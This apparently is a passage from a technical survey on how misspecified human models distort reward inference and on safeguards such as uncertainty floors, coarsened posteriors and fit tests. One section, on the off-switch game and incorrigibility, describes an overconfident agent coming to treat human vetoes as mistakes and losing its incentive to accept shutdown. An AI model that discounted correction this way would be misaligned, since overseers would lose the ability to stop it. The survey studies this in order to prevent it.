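Every method of reward learning assumes some link between what people want and what they do. For demonstrations, the usual assumption is an exponential likelihood known as Boltzmann rationality. But real people are short-sighted, misjudge how the world works and make systematic mistakes. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, because the theoretical worst cases are terrible but the experiments are reassuring.

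#### Small errors in the human model

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that when actions are continuous, a nearly correct human model does not guarantee a nearly correct reward. They studied maximum likelihood, which picks the single reward function that best explains the demonstrations. They proved that for any dataset and any tolerance ε, there is a possible human whose behaviour differs from the assumed model by less than ε in KL divergence, in every state and for every reward function, but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The squared distance between the two rewards is more than half the largest that the set of reward functions allows.

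The proof relies on a very narrow spike in a probability density adding little to the KL divergence. Suppose the model predicts that a person picks a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Under one reward, the real person picks from a strip one millionth wide a thousand times more often than predicted. That strip still accounts for only 0.1% of their choices, and the KL divergence between the real and predicted distributions is about 0.006 nats. An observed action inside the strip should multiply that reward's odds by about a thousand, but a learner using the assumed model doesn't make this update. The theorem places such spikes on exactly the actions in the dataset.

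Hong and colleagues regard this construction as unlikely in practice, since people's quirks have no reason to line up with the data. They then prove a positive result under two assumptions. The first is that the data single out one best reward. The second is strong log-concavity, which says that the log-probability of an action, as a function of the reward parameters θ, curves downwards by at least a constant c everywhere. Roughly, raising the reward for chocolate can never make someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. If this holds for both the real human and the model, then:

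E[ ‖θ_inferred − θ_true‖² ] ≤ (2/c) · average KL divergence between the human and the model

The average is over the states that the human visits under the true reward. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error. The bound does not depend on the number of demonstrations, so it stays the same as more demonstrations narrow a posterior built on the same human model.

For specific biases, the bound can be too loose to use. If the human misjudges the transition probabilities by at most Δ (the sum of absolute errors for any one action), the KL divergence is at most 2·|A|·R_max·Δ/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. With five actions, rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound for Δ = 0.01 is 10 nats. A model that guessed uniformly among the five actions would diverge by only 1.6 nats from a person who always took the same one.

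The experiments were much more encouraging than this limit. In three gridworlds, an agent had to infer the reward at a goal from demonstrators who either underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about the future. In a version of the game Lunar Lander, it had to infer the position of the landing pad from demonstrators who misjudged the engine's power or had not finished learning the game. In all these tests, a small error in the human model led to a small error in the inferred reward.

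Hong and colleagues also collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these people and treated its behaviour as the true human behaviour. The inferred reward became steadily more accurate as they moved the assumed human model from near-optimal play towards this policy. This result supports working on better human models, though the agent had only one unknown number to infer in each environment.

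#### What the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate characterised exactly which errors in a human model are tolerable. Their analysis assumes unlimited data, so it describes what the learner eventually converges to. In the first of two papers, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they require the inferred reward to have exactly the same optimal policies as the true one.

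- Boltzmann rationality meets this standard if the person gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest probability. The exact frequencies do not matter.
- The assumption that people act optimally tolerates no misspecification at all.
- Maximum causal entropy, a third common model in which people trade reward against randomness, falls between the other two.

If the learner must rank all policies correctly, the only error it can have in a Boltzmann-rational model of human choice is a wrong value for β, the parameter for how reliably people choose. This tolerance is still useful because β is hard to measure.

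Their second paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), allows approximate answers. It measures the distance between two reward functions after removing differences that never affect the ranking of policies, such as scale and potential shaping. A distance of 0 means the same ranking, and 1 means the reverse ranking. Under this measure, assuming Boltzmann rationality keeps the error in the inferred reward below ε only if the person behaves exactly as a Boltzmann-rational agent would with some reward within ε of the true one.

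Skalse and Abate then prove that no continuous human model is robust to small changes in behaviour in general. Almost identical policies can come from rewards that rank policies in opposite ways. This can happen, for example, when a person is almost indifferent, because slight preferences in opposite directions produce nearly the same behaviour. Acting on the wrong preference would then be only slightly worse by the person's own standards, so the theorem is less alarming than it first appears.

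Their result on discount factors is harder to dismiss. If the learner assumes the wrong discount factor γ, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can be at least 0.5, however small the error. This happens because of potential shaping, which for γ = 0.99 adds 0.99·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward without changing the behaviour of someone whose discount factor is 0.99. If the correct factor is 0.98, the additions no longer cancel and leave an extra 0.01·Φ(s′) at each step. A state with Φ = 1,000 then gains 10 points of unintended reward per visit. The same result holds for a slightly wrong model of the environment's transitions.

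Hong and colleagues also tested a wrong discount factor and found only small errors. This is compatible with the theorem, which allows any reward function, because an agent that must infer a single number cannot add a large shaping term. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the reward functions could avoid the problem if the true reward remains in the restricted set. A prior that makes very large values of Φ implausible should also help. The theorem is therefore a warning mainly for flexible reward models with weak priors.

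They also criticise how Hong and colleagues measure error. The rewards R and −R rank policies in opposite orders, but multiplying both by a small enough positive number makes the ordinary distance between them arbitrarily small, so a bound on that distance does not by itself guarantee good behaviour.

### A missing reward feature

An agent cannot be uncertain about the weight of a feature that its model leaves out. Suppose a delivery robot learns from ratings of its routes. The true reward is t − 2d, where t is minutes saved and d is the disturbance to neighbours. Across 100 rated routes, t is typically about 1, and d is a tenth of t, give or take 0.1. The ratings have noise with a standard deviation of 1, and each weight has a standard normal prior. The robot then considers a new route that saves 5 minutes but causes a disturbance of 4, which gives it a true reward of −3.

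| Features in the model | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | CVaR at q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes saved only | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Minutes saved and disturbance | 0.6 | 2.5 | −4.6 |

With both features, the robot has learned little about disturbance because the rated routes caused little of it. That uncertainty puts a large penalty on the new route, and a cautious robot refuses it if it can stay put for a reward of zero. Without the disturbance feature, the new route looks like an ordinary fast one. The weight on minutes saved absorbs the effect of the small disturbances in the data and falls from 1 to about 0.8.

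More ratings of similar routes would raise the smaller model's cautious value towards 4. Mindermann and colleagues found the same false confidence in their experiments on active reward learning.

### Options the person did not have

A choice is informative only relative to the alternatives the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because dull packaging kept them from noticing a cheaper, larger one. A robot that believes the shopper considered both packets concludes that people like to pay more for fewer peanuts.

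The robot becomes more confident in the false conclusion with each purchase. Suppose it uses β = 3 and considers two hypotheses, that the shopper prefers the flashy packet by 1 unit of reward or that the shopper prefers the plain one by 1 unit. Each purchase multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by e³, or about 20, and five purchases multiply them by more than 3 million. With the correct choice set, which contains only one packet, the purchases would leave the odds unchanged.

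Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four gridworlds with lava and a goal. A simulated human gave the best demonstration available, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from a different set of demonstrations. The next table compares each robot's return with that of a robot that used the correct set. Each row covers 24 trials, and "best demonstration" means the best one in either set.

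| Robot's assumed set | Could the human give the best demonstration? | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than the real set | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Larger than the real set | Yes | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Larger than the real set | No | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.06 | 6.38 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did no harm. The high mean in the last row comes from a few disasters, the worst with a regret of 24.7. These can occur when the human's demonstration is the worst one in the robot's assumed set. In the paper's example, the human has only bad routes to choose from and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumes shorter routes with less lava were available, so it infers that the human wants long routes through lava.

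The robot's belief tended to be too narrow when it assumed the human was choosing from a smaller set than the real one, and too wide when it assumed a larger one. A belief that is too wide is not necessarily safe. In another test, the human considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed they could also have stopped elsewhere to avoid the lava. The robot was less certain than it should have been, but it still performed worse, with a regret of 0.67. These robots planned for the average reward. A cautious criterion might have prevented some of the losses, but not where the belief had narrowed around the opposite of the truth.

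### False certainty and deference

An agent's uncertainty about its reward can also give it a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, formalises this idea. Let U be the value of a planned action minus the value of not taking it. If the agent simply acts, it expects E[U]. If it first lets a person who knows U veto the action, it expects E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from deferring is therefore:

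E[max(U, 0)] − E[U] = E[max(−U, 0)]

This is positive as long as the agent thinks the action might be harmful, and it falls to zero when the agent becomes certain that the action isn't harmful.

In the running example with biased labels, U, the uncertain action's value minus 1.0, has a posterior mean of 0.5. With no labels, a risk-neutral agent expects to gain 0.198 from deferring. This falls to 0.0014 after 17 labels and about 0.000000005 after 99. The real gain from a correct veto is 0.3 throughout. If the agent also believes that people decide wrongly 2% of the time, then after only 8 labels it expects to do better by ignoring vetoes. After 99 labels, it would treat a veto as a slip, because it would put the chance that the veto was right at about 1 in 70,000.

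*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, 2017) examines this trade-off. When people sometimes give orders that go against their own interests, a robot that infers their preferences can serve them better than one that always obeys. But in the paper's simulations, a robot whose model lacked features that people cared about could do worse than an obedient one. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) makes the point about shutdown commands. Carey constructs scenarios in which a programmer's mistake in the set of reward functions removes the agent's incentive to obey, even though that incentive is meant to handle mistakes.

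If an agent's model is correct, obeying a mistaken veto makes people worse off, so one reply is that an agent that is certain what people want should not defer. But an agent computes the same posterior from a given set of labels whether they are good or biased, so it cannot tell whether its model is correct.

A better reply is that vetoes are evidence. In the example, each independent veto multiplies the odds that the action is harmful by 49, so five in a row would persuade even the agent with 99 labels to stop. But the number of vetoes required grows in proportion to the number of biased labels, and after 999 labels the agent would need 35. The agent also has to wait for those vetoes and interpret them correctly. If it attributed them all to one confused person, it would count them as little more than a single veto.

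The argument applies only to agents whose deference comes from uncertainty about the reward. People can build a system that stops on command regardless of its posterior. Carey favours designs in which obedience to shutdown commands depends on one small, verified component instead of the whole reward model. An agent could also reserve some probability that all its hypotheses are wrong, but it would have to keep ordinary labels from driving that probability to zero.

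## Safeguards against relaxing too early

When all labels share a bias, more of them make an agent less cautious without making it more accurate. Safeguards against this either limit how confident the agent can become from labels or require other evidence before it relaxes. They catch different errors, and most have some drawback if the reward model was right.

### Floors on uncertainty

A floor is a minimum level of uncertainty that no amount of ordinary data can remove. The simplest kind allows for one unknown error that affects every label. The designer guesses its standard deviation, b, and the agent adds b² to its posterior variance. In the running example, the safe action is worth 1.0 and the uncertain action has a posterior mean of 1.5. After n labels, the uncertain action's cautious value at q = 0.05 is now:

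1.5 − 2.06 · √( 1/(1 + n) + b² )

More labels shrink 1/(1 + n) but don't change b². The agent switches to the uncertain action once the square root of their sum falls below 0.242, which takes 17 labels with b = 0 and 53 with b = 0.2. With b = 0.3 the agent never switches, because the square root stays above 0.3 and the cautious value levels off at 0.88.

A floor also lets the tail fraction q determine whether the agent ever switches, whereas without one a stricter q only delays the switch. With b = 0.2, the agent eventually switches at q = 0.05 but never at q = 0.01, where the penalty cannot fall below 0.53.

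In the biased-label case, where every label is 0.8 too high, a floor of 0.3 prevents the mistake and a floor of 0.2 only delays it. The designer cannot determine from the labels which floor to choose. The floor should also apply to the difference between two actions rather than to each action separately, because if people overrate both equally, the errors cancel and the agent has no reason to be cautious.

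### The misspecification term in confidence sets

Research on misspecified linear bandits derives a floor from an explicit assumption. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among actions with noisy rewards. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) describes a version in which each observed reward is a weighted sum of d known features, plus noise and an unknown error that depends on the action and never exceeds ε.

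Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, bounded the error of the fitted weighted sum for any action. With about m well-spread observations and a small permitted failure probability set by δ, the error is at most:

2ε√d + √( (4d/m) · log(1/δ) )

Only the second term shrinks with data. With 10 features, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the first term stays at 0.32. The second falls to the same size after about 1,800 observations and to 0.04 after 100,000.

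The factor √d appears because small errors at the observed actions can add up when the learner extrapolates to other actions. Lattimore and colleagues also prove that, for some sets of features, the number of queries needed to find an action within about ε of the best grows exponentially with d. A floor equal to ε would therefore often be too low.

Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, extended this to flexible reward functions. They widen the confidence interval for action x after t observations by:

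ε · √(t/λ) · σ(x)

Here σ(x) is the posterior standard deviation and λ is the noise variance that the model assumes. If an action receives a share p of the observations and its reward is uncorrelated with those of the other actions, σ(x) is close to √(λ/(pt)), so the extra width tends to ε/√p. This is ε for an action that receives every observation and 10ε for one that receives 1% of them. For an action that nobody tries, the extra width keeps growing. The bound is loose for such uncorrelated actions, but the extra width is largest for those with the least data, which suits a cautious agent. Bogunovic and Krause add the width to the estimate to encourage exploration. A cautious agent would subtract it instead, which works because the interval is valid in both directions.

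They also show that a loss proportional to ε in every round is unavoidable in general. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) finds an exception when the model's error at each action is smaller than that action's shortfall from the best one. Overoptimisation breaks this condition, because a poor response can look better than the best one only if the model's error is at least as large as the shortfall.

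All these formulas need a value for ε. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) argues that knowing a model is wrong, without a limit on how wrong, is no better than having no model. Bogunovic and Krause are more optimistic. One of their methods does nearly as well as if ε were known. It runs several copies of the learner, each of which assumes half as much misspecification as the one before. Each copy has a theoretical limit on its loss, and a controller drops any copy whose rewards fall so far behind another's that it must have exceeded its limit.

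The two results are compatible because total loss can be low even when the error bars for some actions are unreliable. Bogunovic and Krause also assume that the agent observes true rewards. If the agent instead observes human labels that are all 0.8 too high, those labels give the controller no evidence against the copies that assume too little misspecification.

### Tempered and coarsened posteriors

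Tempering a posterior means raising the likelihood to a power below 1, so that each label counts as only a fraction of one. A fixed power corrects a posterior that is too narrow by a constant factor. For example, if every label was entered nine times, a power of 1/9 restores the right width. But a fixed power does not protect against bias. At a power of 1/2, the agent in the running example switches after 33 labels instead of 17, and its penalty still falls to zero.

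Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, make the power fall as data accumulate. They imagine ideal data that follow the model exactly, of which the real data are a slightly corrupted copy. The learner does not know how large the corruption is, so it puts an exponential distribution with mean 1/M on its size, measured in KL divergence. It then conditions on the ideal data being that close to the real data, instead of identical to them. The result is approximately a tempered posterior with power 1/(1 + n/M), so n labels count as:

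effective labels = 1/(1/n + 1/M)

The effective number of labels never exceeds M. If M = 25, for example, 25 labels count as 12.5, 100 as 20 and 1,000 as 24.4. The agent in the running example needs just over 16 effective labels before it switches at q = 0.05. It reaches that number after 45 labels if M = 25, but never does if M = 16.

In this example, capping the effective labels at M is the same as assuming that all labels share an error with variance 1/M. The table compares a cap with a floor of the same size. The floor is slightly stricter because it adds the variance after the update, whereas the cap applies to the likelihood, so the prior also limits the remaining uncertainty. The posterior mean stays at 1.5 throughout.

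| Standard deviation of shared error | Equivalent cap M | Labels before switching, floor | Labels before switching, cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 17 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 53 | 45 |
| 0.3 | 11 | Never | Never |

A learner with a cap can still detect large departures. Miller and Dunson test whether the chance of success in a two-outcome experiment is exactly one half. To tolerate corruption that shifts the average by about 0.02, they set M = 1,250. If the observed average is 0.51 after 100,000 trials, the ordinary posterior probability of one half is less than one in a million, but the coarsened probability is about 96%. If the observed average is 0.56, the coarsened probability falls to about 0.4%.

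The method needs little extra computation, and sampling is often faster because the tempered likelihood is flatter. Its main drawback, as Miller and Dunson acknowledge, is that the posterior is wider than necessary when the model is nearly right. The posterior also stays centred roughly where the biased labels put it, so the method fails if the bias is larger than the designer allowed for.

A single cap for a whole dataset can also make the agent more cautious about one kind of situation when it receives labels about another. Suppose M = 25 and people have given 25 labels about cooking, which count as 12.5. If they then give 1,000 labels about driving, the power falls to 1/42 and the cooking labels count as only 0.6, so the agent becomes much more cautious about cooking despite having no new evidence about it. Separate caps for separate kinds of situation would avoid this.

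### Tests of fit

Floors and caps apply whether or not anything is wrong. The designer can also test how well the model fits, and keep or restore caution if there is evidence that the model is wrong. In a predictive check, the designer simulates labels from the fitted model and compares them with real ones. This would reveal the error of the earlier agent, which assumed a straight-line reward when the true reward was curved, provided that the agent had ratings from across the whole range.

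Checking the model against labels from the same biased source cannot detect the bias, because the model has learned it along with the true values. Ensemble scores cannot reveal a shared error in Afrin and Shihab's proof for the same reason. Even a thousand held-out labels from the same people would only give a more precise estimate of how well the model agrees with them.

Far fewer labels from an independent source can reveal the bias. In the running example, 15 labels from people without the bias would average about 0.7, while the model predicts 1.5. After 99 biased labels, that gap is about three standard errors. If people overrate all actions by the same amount, the designer can spread the 15 labels over many actions instead of collecting 15 for each. The outside source must be free of the bias, which is hard to confirm. The two-anchor certificate described earlier relaxes this requirement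 but needs a second outside signal and far more data.

#### Where to test

Held-out labels usually come from the same kinds of situation as the training data, so a low average error on them can hide large errors elsewhere. Lattimore and colleagues point out that when test cases come from the training distribution, the average squared error approaches about ε². The error for the worst action can be √d times as large as ε, and an optimiser searching for high scores may well find that action.

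A test on familiar cases can reveal very little, as with the earlier delivery robot, whose model left out disturbance to neighbours. On those cases, the missing feature adds only 4% to the variance of the ratings around the model's predictions. Detecting that at two standard errors takes about 5,000 ratings, even if the designer knows exactly how noisy people's ratings are. A single rating of the new route would be about −3 where the model predicts 4, a gap of more than six standard deviations. Tests therefore reveal most when they cover what the agent plans to do next, and designers should run them before it acts.

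A model can fit human behaviour well and still estimate the reward poorly. Hong and colleagues' positive result also requires log-concavity, which a test of fit cannot establish.

#### Whether any hypothesis explains a correction

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that tests how well its hypotheses fit human input as it learns. The robot models people as Boltzmann-rational, with unknown feature weights θ. Most methods fix β, the parameter for how reliably people choose, but this robot estimates β and θ together. If no θ explains the input well, the most probable β is low for every θ.

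They illustrate this with a robot arm that moves a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot considers three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop.

- A perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup near the table led to the right weights and a high β.
- A real person's noisier demonstration of the same goal led to the right weights and a somewhat lower β.
- A perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, which was not among the features, led to the lowest β and a belief spread almost evenly over all weights.

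In the third case, the robot did not become confident in a wrong reward. When β is zero, all weights make the input equally likely, so the robot keeps its prior belief and does not relax its caution.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot stop and ask for clarification if the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ. In other settings, they suggest that it could ignore the input and continue its task. Ignoring the input is risky when a correction may be the only sign of a missing feature, so a cautious agent should treat an unexplained correction as a reason to slow down.

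The method requires extra computation, and it learns less from clumsy people even when the robot could have represented their goals. Its main weakness is that it can miss misspecification when a wrong hypothesis happens to explain the input well. Bobu and colleagues expect this to be more common with more expressive sets of hypotheses, because the robot can mistake misspecification for slight noise. Varied input helps because, even if each correction fits some wrong hypothesis, no single hypothesis may fit them all. The researchers tested the method only on motion planning with a few features.

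### Caution that fades only if the models explain the data

In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (2025), Lanzani makes caution depend continuously on fit. The paper comes from economics and concerns an agent that chooses repeatedly, observes outcomes and knows how much each outcome is worth. The agent has several models of how actions lead to outcomes, and updates its beliefs about them with Bayes' rule. Under each model, it computes the entropic value of an action's utility, using the earlier formula with τ = 1/λ. It then averages these values over its beliefs. A larger λ means more concern that the models are wrong. After t rounds, the agent sets:

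λ = (log-likelihood ratio)/(c · t)

The log-likelihood ratio measures how much better the history fits the best distribution in a much broader set than the best of the agent's own models. If one of the agent's models is right, the average ratio tends to zero and caution disappears. If all of them are wrong in a way that shows in the data, the average tends to a positive number and some caution remains. The constant c controls how much misfit the agent tolerates.

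Lanzani's simplest example is a bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A correct bet earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and staying out earns 0. The agent considers only two hypotheses, that heads has a probability of 90% or that it has a probability of 40%. The 40% hypothesis is closer to the truth in KL divergence, so an ordinary Bayesian agent eventually bets on tails and loses 0.2 per round on average. Under Lanzani's rule, the average misfit tends to 0.081 nats. Betting on tails then looks worse than staying out if λ exceeds 0.405, which happens if c is below 0.2. If heads really had a probability of 40%, the average misfit would tend to zero, and the agent would bet on tails and gain 0.2 per round on average.

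Lanzani proves that with a suitable c, the agent's long-run average is close to at least what it could have guaranteed itself, and close to the best possible if its models are right. The proof requires that the same model fit best whatever the agent does, and the right c depends on the problem. Rules that react more weakly or more strongly to misfit fail one of the two requirements in some problems. If a misspecified agent's behaviour settles down, the speed of the reaction determines where it ends up:

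- If concern grows too slowly, the agent acts on the closest model with no caution.
- If concern grows too fast, it prepares for the worst outcome that its models consider possible.
- If concern is proportional to the average misfit, it stays moderately cautious.

An agent may also never settle on one policy. In Lanzani's application to monetary policy, the central bank's models fit the data well under a conservative policy but underestimate how variable inflation becomes under an aggressive one. Under the conservative policy, the fit improves and the bank becomes less concerned that its models are wrong, so it tries the aggressive policy. The fit then worsens, and the bank returns to the conservative policy. This form of reversible relaxation is acceptable only if a period of the aggressive policy does no lasting harm.

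The agent can also be slow to retreat, because λ depends on the average over the whole history. Suppose the agent retreats when the average misfit reaches 0.05 nats. If it has had 1,000 well-explained rounds and then tries a policy with a misfit of 0.1 nats per round, it takes another 1,000 rounds to retreat. An average over recent rounds would react faster but trigger more false alarms.

The guarantee does not cover biased feedback. If the agent treats human labels as the outcomes, a model can fit biased labels perfectly, and in the running example the average misfit tends to zero. The agent is then safe and successful only as measured by the labels.

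### Robust optimisation over Bayesian ambiguity sets

Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the action with the best worst case over an ambiguity set, a collection of probability distributions around an estimate. In *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021), the decision maker finds the worst case within a given KL distance of each model and averages the results over the posterior. When that distance is small, the average is close to the posterior mean adjusted by a multiple of the standard deviation. *Distributionally Robust Optimisation with Bayesian Ambiguity Sets* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2024) uses the posterior to build a single set and takes the worst case over all of it.

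A misspecified posterior can put such a set in the wrong place. *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2025) gives an example in which 20% of the data are outliers that pull the posterior to one side. The true distribution has a KL divergence of 0.38 from the posterior's prediction, compared with 0.18 for a distribution whose mean is much too high. A set large enough to include the true distribution also includes many false and possibly very pessimistic ones.

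Their solution replaces both the posterior and the measure of distance. The new distance, maximum mean discrepancy, is the largest difference between two distributions' averages over a class of smooth functions, so a few extreme points have limited influence. They prove that the set contains the truth with high probability if its radius is at least:

distance from the truth to the closest model + a term that shrinks as 1/√n

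The first part is another floor, and the designer again has to estimate it.

The method was tested on a stocking problem in which each unit of unmet demand costs 8 and each unsold unit costs 3. In one test, there were only 20 observations, and demand had two peaks but the model allowed only one. The ordinary Bayesian methods needed very large ambiguity sets and made costly, conservative decisions. The robust method did much better, though a method with no model did about as well or slightly better. When outliers made up 10% or 20% of the training data, the robust method had the best balance of average cost and variability. Without outliers, the ordinary Bayesian ambiguity sets did better, and they also took less computation.

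The method protects against a minority of bad data, but not against a bias shared by every label. If a share η of the data is contaminated, the prediction's distance from the clean distribution is guaranteed to be at most 4η plus a term that shrinks with n. With a standard Gaussian kernel, no two distributions can be more than about 1.4 apart, so the guarantee rules nothing out once η exceeds about 35%.

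### Relaxing slowly and tightening quickly

Becoming bolder by mistake can do more damage than becoming more cautious by mistake, so a designer can make the steps towards boldness smaller. Suppose the agent multiplies its floor by 0.9 each time it passes an outside test and by 2 each time it fails one. The floor then falls in the long run only if fewer than about 13% of tests fail. A larger increase after each failure would lower that limit.

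This adds little delay if the model is right and the tests seldom raise false alarms. Lowering the floor from 0.3 to 0.2 takes four passes in a row, which requires about five tests on average if 2.3% of tests fail by chance. The rule needs a supply of outside labels, and it misses any error that the outside source shares. The floor also should not fall faster than the evidence allows. Measuring a common bias with 25 unbiased labels leaves an uncertainty of about 0.2, so a much lower floor would need more labels.

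Quick tightening works only if developers have a safe policy to return to. The experiments with iterated RLHF suggest that further training may not repair a damaged policy, so developers can save a policy before each relaxation and restore it if a test fails. They also have to keep testing the saved policy, since the environment may have changed. They should save the earlier reward posterior or reward model too, because a restored policy would otherwise train on the same wrong reward again.

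Restoring an earlier policy doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Irreversible actions therefore have to be tested before the agent is allowed to take them, using simulations, descriptions or small trials. The size of each step should also depend on how soon an error would show. If harm takes a month to appear, an agent that relaxes its constraints every day can take 30 steps before the first warning.

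### The cost of a floor when the model is right

The main objection to floors is that they lose value forever if the model was right. In the running example, an agent with a floor of 0.3 always takes the safe action. If the labels are accurate, it loses 0.5 per decision, or 500 over 1,000 decisions, and more ordinary labels will not change that. If the labels are 0.8 too high, the floor saves 0.3 per decision. The floor therefore raises expected value only if the probability of that bias is above 62.5%.

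This is a good argument against a uniform floor when mistakes do little harm. But if the uncertain action would lose 10 instead of 0.3 when the labels are wrong, the floor is worthwhile once the probability of bias exceeds about 5%. A designer can therefore keep high floors for actions with severe or irreversible consequences and low ones elsewhere.

Under Lanzani's rule, caution fades if the models are right, which seems to answer the objection more completely. But caution also fades if a shared bias makes wrong models fit the labels. A rule that uses only the labels can't detect this kind of error, so it has to be equally cautious whether the labels are accurate or biased. This means accepting either some loss when they are accurate or some risk when they are biased.

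The designer can avoid that choice by gathering outside evidence. The floor stops ordinary labels from removing caution, but the designer can still lower it after an independent check, so it is less permanent than the objection implies. Suppose 25 outside labels show no bias and justify lowering the floor from 0.3 to 0.2. The agent can then take the uncertain action once it has at least 53 ordinary labels. If obtaining each outside label reduces reward by one unit, the agent recovers the loss after 50 decisions.
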